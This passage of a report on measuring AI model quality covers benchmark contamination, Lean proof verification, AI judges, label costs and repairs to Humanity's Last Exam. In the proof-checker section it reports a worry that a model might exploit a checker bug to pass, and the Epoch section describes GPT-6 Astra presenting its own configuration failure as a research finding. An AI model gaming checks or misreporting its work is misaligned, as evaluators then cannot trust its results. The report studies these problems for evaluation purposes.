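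The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. This makes narrow tests more misleading, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the function names the tests require. The tests then have higher sensitivity for that model than for one that solves the problem afresh. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, notes that OpenAI may also have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores.

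OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but less than five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail with the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. An audit like this is a good use of expert time because correcting one test improves the verdicts on every model.

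### Proof checkers and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proofs allow a much stricter check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel verifies each step of a proof against the rules of logic. Until recently, translating a proof into such a language took too much work for routine use. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

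On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read that much overnight, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification rests on four findings.

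1. **The formal statement is right.** It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that wrote it, well before the proof existed.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
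4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Computers can do everything on this list except the first item. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent checkers needed less than 28 minutes for the entire proof. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and explained in words why the formal statements mean what mathematicians mean by them.

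Errors can slip through at that last step. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it. Some statements are much harder to inspect. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones.

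A valid proof may prove something other than the intended theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of its AI-written mathematics results. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but an evaluator who assumed that every file that compiles proves the main theorem would be wrong for about 13% of them.

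The number of expert labels needed therefore depends on who writes the statement. If a benchmark supplies it, experts check each statement once, and the computer can then grade every model's proofs. If the model writes the statement and the proof, an expert has to read the statement in each new output. A failed check is also weak evidence that an argument is wrong, because a sound proof in ordinary prose fails until someone translates it into a form the computer can check.

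The checkers are software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to worries that a model might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless asked, but wrote con-leche in response to these worries. Con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

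### Tools, rubrics and trained evaluators

Most tasks have neither unit tests nor formal proofs, but a judge can still gather evidence. If an AI agent reports that it has updated a database, a judge that reads only the report cannot tell whether the database changed. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that query the database, rerun the code, or look up a claimed drug dosage in current prescribing information. These judges' errors should be less likely to coincide with the model's, because the evidence comes from outside both the judge and the model. But a search cannot settle a claim that no source covers, and a judge can still misread what it finds.

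You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found no consistent improvement over judges without tools. However, these benchmarks mainly test whether a judge shares people's preferences, which often can't be looked up, so they are a poor test of whether tools help.

Rubrics help by replacing one vague question with many specific ones. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) wrote a codebook of errors that occur in public policy studies and tested whether AI models could use it to find planted errors. Early reasoning models from 18 months before the study found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold within a year.

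Finding 99% of errors corresponds roughly to a specificity of 99%, but the savings also depend on how many good outputs the judge passes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. If the judge also passes 99% of its good outputs, τ can reach 9.7. If it raises false alarms on 10% of them, τ is at most 1.9, barely higher than for the judge in the running example. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied false alarms, but with an earlier model than the one that found 99% of errors. A strong model's own errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. A rubric does not remove favouritism, as the self-preference on HealthBench's medical criteria showed.

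An evaluator can also train a judge for one task. Fine-tuned judges roughly doubled the value of a human rating when Fisch and colleagues used them on machine-written summaries, but training takes labels too. Suppose 5,000 labels produced a judge with a ρ² of 0.8. The evaluator would then need about 80 labels instead of 384 to measure the score of the model in the running example to within 3 points. The total labels saved would not exceed the 5,000 used for training until the seventeenth model, and by then the judge would be grading outputs quite unlike those it learned from. Training therefore makes most sense where suitable labels already exist, for example because customers or reviewers produce them anyway.

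### What it costs to show that a judge is accurate enough

Before using a judge to replace many labels, an evaluator has to establish that it makes few mistakes. Suppose the judge agrees with the labels on all of 300 randomly chosen outputs. A judge that was wrong on 1% of outputs would do this 4.9% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. When the judge makes no errors in the sample, this bound is about 3 divided by the number of labels, the same rule used earlier to bound the share of wrong passes.

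This is a strong result for a model that is wrong on 10% of its outputs, because the judge makes at most a tenth as many mistakes. The 300 labels alone would give the model's score to within 3.4 points. Adding 10,000 judge verdicts would narrow the margin to about 1.3 points, even if the judge's error rate were as high as 1%.

The same 300 labels are much less informative when the model is wrong only 2% of the time. The judge might be making half as many mistakes as the model, in which case τ is between 2 and 2.9, depending on whether the judge passes wrong answers or fails correct ones. The raw verdicts could also be off by a full percentage point, half of the model's error rate.

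To show that the judge's error rate is at most a tenth of this model's, the evaluator would have to show that it is no higher than 0.2%. For that, the judge must agree with all 1,500 labels in a sample, and a judge with a true error rate of 0.1% would have only a 22% chance of doing so. Yet the evaluator could use 1,500 labels to measure the model's score to within 0.7 points without a judge. Each time the model's error rate halves, this test of the judge requires twice as many labels.

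| Model's error rate | Error-free labels needed to show that the judge makes at most a tenth as many mistakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 300 |
| 2% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 3,000 |
| 0.2% | 15,000 |

Such a certificate also covers only the model whose outputs the evaluator labelled. Proof checkers avoid much of this labelling because their reliability comes from a mathematical argument instead of a sample. The validity of the Riemann proof did not depend on how often con-leche had been right before. An evaluator can audit tests and reference answers directly, once for all models, but the history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that even three reviewers per problem may miss a lot.

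### Tasks without a known easier check

Some outputs take much the same skill to judge as to produce. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts in Poland. When another AI model graded their work, its marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee. Newer models would probably write and grade better. But a legal ruling can't be run like code to see whether it works, and two good rulings on the same case may reason differently, so a comparison with a single reference answer is limited evidence of a ruling's quality.

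Business strategies and research plans may also take years to show results. A judge has to form its own view of the problem to evaluate them, and *No Free Labels* found that judges were weakest on questions they could not answer themselves. If the evaluated model is stronger than the judge, an evaluator should expect the factor-of-two limit to apply.

Parts of these outputs may still be easy to check. A program can look up whether the statutes a ruling cites exist and whether its quotations are accurate. Suppose 90% of a model's rulings are good, and such a check catches 30% of the bad ones and never fails a good one. The check would save up to 28% of the labels, but experts would still have to judge the legal reasoning in the rest.

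## Where ground truth comes from when models outperform their graders

Tasks without an easier check still depend on expert grades, which become harder to get as models improve, because fewer people know enough to grade the work and they need longer to find mistakes. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran there. Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader who read only the write-up could easily have accepted that finding.

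For the executive decision tasks in *EuroExec*, an expert took about five hours to grade six models' answers to one question. Two experts graded every answer, so grading the 413 questions took more than 4,000 hours. Writing questions that were hard enough was also slow. Writers had to revise each question until a model's answers met no more than 60% of its checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average.

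Leading models also tend to be close in quality, and detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many grades.

### What halving the number of grades changes

Suppose an evaluation needs 1,000 randomly drawn expert grades, each taking two hours. A judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve that number. The table compares this case with using no judge and with using a judge that cuts the number to a tenth. It assumes 20 experts who each work five hours a week at $150 an hour.

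| | No judge | Each grade worth two | Each grade worth ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades needed | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Expert hours | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Duration | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Cost | $300,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Smallest detectable lead if the evaluator spends all 2,000 hours | 4.4 points | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |

The last row is for direct human votes between two models, with an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

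The factor of two can be seen as a large saving because it saves $150,000 and ten weeks, which may determine whether the results arrive before a model's release. An evaluator who can afford only 600 of the 1,000 grades can now do the study.

The other reading is that expert grading is still the same kind of work. The evaluator still has to recruit and vet specialists and pay for about 500 new grades when the next model arrives. If the next two models are half as far apart and each grade takes three hours, the study needs 12,000 hours without a judge and 6,000 with one. Even with the judge, that is three times the original number of hours. An evaluator who can afford only 100 grades still can't get a reliable answer.

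The right reading depends on how far the number of labels available is from the number the evaluation needs. In *EuroExec*, the six models differed so much that a typical random sample of 100 questions separated every neighbouring pair in the ranking at the 1% significance level. Halving the 413 questions would probably have left the ranking unchanged, with or without a judge.

### Errors that the correction keeps

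PPI removes the judge's departures from the labels, but not the labels' departures from the truth. The estimate centres on the average label, so its bias is

share of outputs that are bad but labelled good − share that are good but labelled bad

Suppose a model errs on 3% of outputs and the labels are wrong on 5%. The result depends on which way the labels err:

| Label errors | Average label | Apparent error rate of the model | Share of rejected outputs that are really bad |
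|---|---|---|---|
| All reject good outputs | 92.0% | 8.0% | 38% |
| 5% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones | 92.3% | 7.7% | 37% |
| Accept every bad output, and reject good outputs that make up 2% of the total | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The true score is 97% in all three rows. More labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

A perfect judge would not help either. In the middle row, its verdicts average 97%, which is the correct score. But the labels average 4.7 points below the verdicts, so the evaluator treats the gap as judge bias and wrongly lowers the score to 92.3%. The judge would also not look very useful, because its squared correlation with these labels is 0.33, which limits the apparent savings factor to at most 1.5.

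Johnson and Kotz proposed applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the labels, but this recovers the true score only if the evaluator knows the labels' error rate very precisely. If the rate is 5% and the evaluator assumes 4%, the formula gives a score of 96.0%, which overstates the model's error rate by a third. To measure the labels' error rate, the evaluator needs more accurate labels.

### Human graders as weak judges

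An expert who grades 95% of outputs correctly is less accurate than a model whose outputs are correct 97% of the time. If a slower procedure, such as a panel that debates each case, gives more reliable verdicts, the evaluator can treat those verdicts as the ground truth and the expert as a judge. The limits on AI judges then apply to the expert too. Adding the expert's grades can make each randomly drawn panel verdict worth at most as much as 1.94 verdicts without them, or only 1.5 if the expert is as likely to misgrade a correct output as an incorrect one. However many outputs the expert grades, the grades can therefore replace at most about half of the panel's verdicts.

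Often no such panel exists. The factor-of-two saving then applies to labels that nobody can supply, and the accuracy of the best available grader limits the evaluation in practice.

### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that HLE's creators wanted a harder test because models already scored above 90% on popular ones such as MMLU. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

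Even so, the answer key contained many errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that a first clean-up in April 2025 removed errors the public had correctly reported. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) later found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined. A model that solved all 99 correctly might have scored only 84% on them.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole test at the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts first reviewed each question, answer and reference solution, and several AI models attempted each question eight times to flag suspicious answers. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs, and a further group of experts decided between them. The outcome was:

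- 668 questions that needed no change
- 1,143 that the experts revised, sometimes only in the reference solution, which does not affect scores
- 689 whose validity remained uncertain

One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often one model accepts the other's proposals if the two are identical. In theory it always accepts them, but according to the answer key it sometimes rejects one because of rounding differences in the hardware.

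The revision raised the scores of seven models by 7.8 to 11.5 points, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose problem or answer it changed.

| Model | All text-only questions, original | All text-only questions, revised | Changed questions only, original | Changed questions only, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
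| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

These figures imply that the changes affected roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. The overall order of the models stayed the same, but the gaps shrank. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from trailing Gemini to leading it, so the errors had lowered some models' scores more than others'.

Part of the increase may come from how Zhai and colleagues found the errors. A wrong reference answer that several models also gave would have looked less suspicious than one they all contradicted. The review therefore probably found more of the errors that had lowered scores than of those that had raised them.

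Errors like these also occur in benchmarks other than HLE. In its latest reviews as of October 2026, Epoch AI judged one of eight benchmarks sound and three flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### When qualified graders disagree

Experts can correct HLE's answer key once and use it to grade every model. *EuroExec*'s questions have no single right answer, and its graders often disagreed. Across all pairs of grades for the same answer, the correlation was 0.29 for scores on a general five-part scale and 0.52 for the share of checklist items met. The checklist's more specific questions therefore reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

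The level of agreement between experts limits how many grades a judge can save. Suppose each grade is the experts' shared view plus an independent deviation. The correlation between two experts' grades is then the share of variance due to the shared view. A judge that reproduced this view perfectly would have a squared correlation of 0.29 with a single expert's scores, so it could save at most 29% of those grades. On the checklist, the limit would be 52%.

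Oddly, the ranking of answers by the AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings matched each other. On the general scale, the rank correlation was 0.48 between the judge and an expert, and 0.35 between two experts. *EuroExec* attributes this to the judge's more widely spread scores, but stretching scores does not change their ranking. By the same reasoning, a more likely cause is that the judge's grades contained less random variation than a single expert's.

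The judge's scores correlated highly with the experts' scores but were inaccurate. The judge gave the best model, Claude Fable 5, 4.54 out of 5, while the experts gave it 4.14. It gave the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, while the experts gave it 3.04. The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, but its gap between first and last was 1.82 points instead of 1.10. On the checklist, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 9.9 points in the judge's scores and by 3.5 in the experts'.

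These experts could still do better work than the models. In a blind comparison on 33 questions, the graders judged that 92.4% of expert-written answers solved the task, compared with 56.9% for Fable 5 on the full question set. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because they had also written the checklists and the questions had been revised until a model did badly on them. But the graders also preferred the expert's answer to every model's in 74% of cases. Graders can therefore disagree widely even when experts still outperform the models.

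Graders may disagree more as models improve. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* reports that human experts assessing complex work agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Both rates were highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's. The source is an unsigned online note, so it is only weak evidence.

Whether disagreement between graders is error depends on what the true score measures. If it measures how often a randomly chosen expert would accept the model's advice, each expert's grade is a correct label, and differences between experts only add variance. If it measures whether the advice is objectively right, at least one of two disagreeing graders has made a mistake. An evaluator should choose between these definitions before collecting any grades.

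### Epoch's hand-graded tests

Epoch AI tests models by a more practical standard, whether Epoch would accept the work from an employee. In October 2026, its staff gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria, but the work on every task would still have needed revision.

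*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again none met the standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of benchmark results. Leading on benchmarks therefore does not show that a model's work would satisfy an employer.

Epoch's staff can grade this work because it is their own job and they still do it better than the models. When Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable basic charts on most first attempts, Epoch partly automated that task and removed it from the test. This keeps the graders ahead of the models, but the test then provides little information about work on which the models have caught up.

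### Fewer but better labels

If the labels are wrong too often, an evaluator can spend more time on each one. Suppose the evaluator has 2,000 hours to grade the model that errs on 3% of outputs. With 1,000 two-hour grades that are wrong on 5% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, the root-mean-square error of the score is about 4.8 points, nearly all of it bias. With 200 ten-hour grades that are always right, the error is 1.2 points.

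Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version from the same makers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Cutting the test from 2,500 questions to 1,000 widens the 95% margin of error for a score of 68% from about 1.8 percentage points to 2.9. That is a small drawback if the refinement removes errors as large as those Zhai and colleagues found.

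Even with better reference answers, the grading still needs checking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, an AI model decides whether each response matches HLE-Diamond's reference answer. Comparing answers is usually much easier than answering the question, but the grader's mistakes would still affect the scores.

Cleaning can also change what a test measures. In *HLE-Verified*, over 92% of the mathematics and biology questions that failed the first review were well posed, and the errors were mostly in the answers or solutions. In engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not determine the validity of about three quarters of such questions. A test that keeps only the questions experts can settle will contain less of the work where judgement matters most.

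### Several experts for each output

A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. If three experts each mislabel 5% of outputs independently, their majority vote mislabels only 0.7%. For the model with a true score of 97%, the average label rises from 92.3% with one expert to 96.3% with the panel.

Having several experts grade each question is usually a waste when comparing two models. If detecting a gap between the models takes 1,000 perfectly labelled questions, the formula in Dorner and Hardt's *Don't Label Twice* implies that it takes about 1,230 questions with one such expert grading each. With three experts per question, it takes 1,030 questions but 3,090 grades. This holds only if the experts' errors do not favour either model. If they overlook one model's subtler mistakes, using one expert per question gives a precise but biased estimate of the gap.

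Experts trained in the same school may also share a mistake, which a majority vote cannot remove. A panel would have to be large where opinions vary as much as in *EuroExec*. If graders' departures from the shared view are independent, that view accounts for 45% of the variance in two graders' average score on the general scale. Reaching 80% would take ten graders on that scale and four on the checklist. A second grade on a sample of outputs is still useful, because the evaluator cannot measure disagreement without it.

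### Real-world outcomes

Outcomes can supply labels that don't depend on a grader's skill or on how persuasive a wrong answer sounds. For example, a forecast can be checked against what later happens, and Amazon's live test of two search systems measured sales directly.

The drawbacks of using outcomes are delay and noise. The result of a business strategy may arrive after the model has been retired, and nobody observes what would have happened under the advice the company rejected. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. If good recommendations succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, outcomes are no better than labels that are right 60% of the time, and detecting a gap between two models takes at least 25 times as many cases as it would with perfect labels. Outcomes therefore work better for frequent decisions with quick results, such as search rankings, than for rare and important ones.

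### Experts assisted by AI

AI can reduce the amount of work experts have to do. At the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), experts write the grading guidance for a scientific task, and a panel of AI models then applies it to the solutions. This makes each new evaluation fast and cheap, but the panel's grades are still judge verdicts, so the evaluator needs some ground-truth labels to correct them. In *HLE-Verified*, the models only flagged suspicious questions and proposed repairs, and experts made the decisions.

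The expert may adopt the assistant's mistakes. Suppose the true score in the running example is 90%, and the expert sees the judge's verdict first and accepts half of its errors.

| | Independent expert | Expert who accepts half of the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judge and label | 90% | 95% |
| PPI estimate, on average | 90% | 86% |
| Apparent ceiling on τ | 1.64 | 3.1 |

When the labels are no longer independent of the judge, the judge looks better and seems to save more labels, but the estimate gets worse. An unexpectedly high savings factor can therefore be a sign of this dependence.

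The evaluator can reduce this risk by asking experts to record a grade before they see any AI output, and by using an assistant unrelated to both the judge and the evaluated model. The evaluator can also measure the assistant's influence by having experts grade a random part of the sample without it, but a precise measurement requires many of the slow grades that the assistant was meant to replace.

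### Rankings without labels

Some methods use only judge verdicts and no labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, an evaluator has to make assumptions to recover the true ranking, and *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) works out what those assumptions are.

One judge giving pass-or-fail verdicts is enough to rank models if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model (constancy) and it is more likely to pass a good output than a bad one. A higher pass rate then always means a better model. If judges may treat their own outputs differently but are otherwise constant, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and at least four models.

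The judge's verdicts alone don't determine the models' true scores. Suppose a judge passes 82% of one model's outputs and 78% of another's. If the judge passes 90% of correct outputs (p) and fails 90% of incorrect ones (q), the true scores are 90% and 85%. If p is 85% and q is 70%, they are about 95% and 87%. The first model is better in both cases, but the size of its lead depends on p and q.

With three or more grades, even the order can be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge grades outputs from 1 to 3, with these results:

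| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.2 |

- If the judge gives a 1 to a fifth of the outputs that deserve a 2, and makes no other mistakes, the true averages are 2.25 for A and 2.30 for B.
- If it gives a 3 to a fifth of the outputs that deserve a 2, they are 2.15 for A and 2.10 for B.

Both explanations fit the verdicts exactly and treat the models alike, but they give opposite rankings, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge of the judge. Vossler and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference. The evaluator states a range of plausible error rates and how much they may vary between models, then checks whether the ranking holds under different assumptions. The resulting intervals are wider but reflect the uncertainty better, and in certain cases they contained the true ranks up to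 30% more often than those from existing methods.

This approach is most defensible when labels are unavailable and the models' scores are far apart. For leading models, it is less safe to assume that the judge's error rates are constant across models, because judges tend to miss more of a stronger model's mistakes and often share errors with particular models. If two models have true scores of 90% and 92%, and the judge in the running example has a sensitivity only 1.8 points lower on the better one, the judge ranks them in the wrong order, and nobody could detect this from the verdicts alone.

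*FUSE* (2026) instead combines unlabelled verdicts from several AI graders to choose the best of 50 answers to each question. On 649 HLE questions, the chosen answers were correct 54.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for answers picked at random and 51.4% for a simple combination of the graders. The best single grader, which an evaluator could identify only with labels, reached 53.5%. The 0.8-point difference is about five questions, too few to show that *FUSE* is better. The result suggests that combining graders without labels can match using labels to choose the best grader, but on questions this hard, neither method did much better than picking at random.
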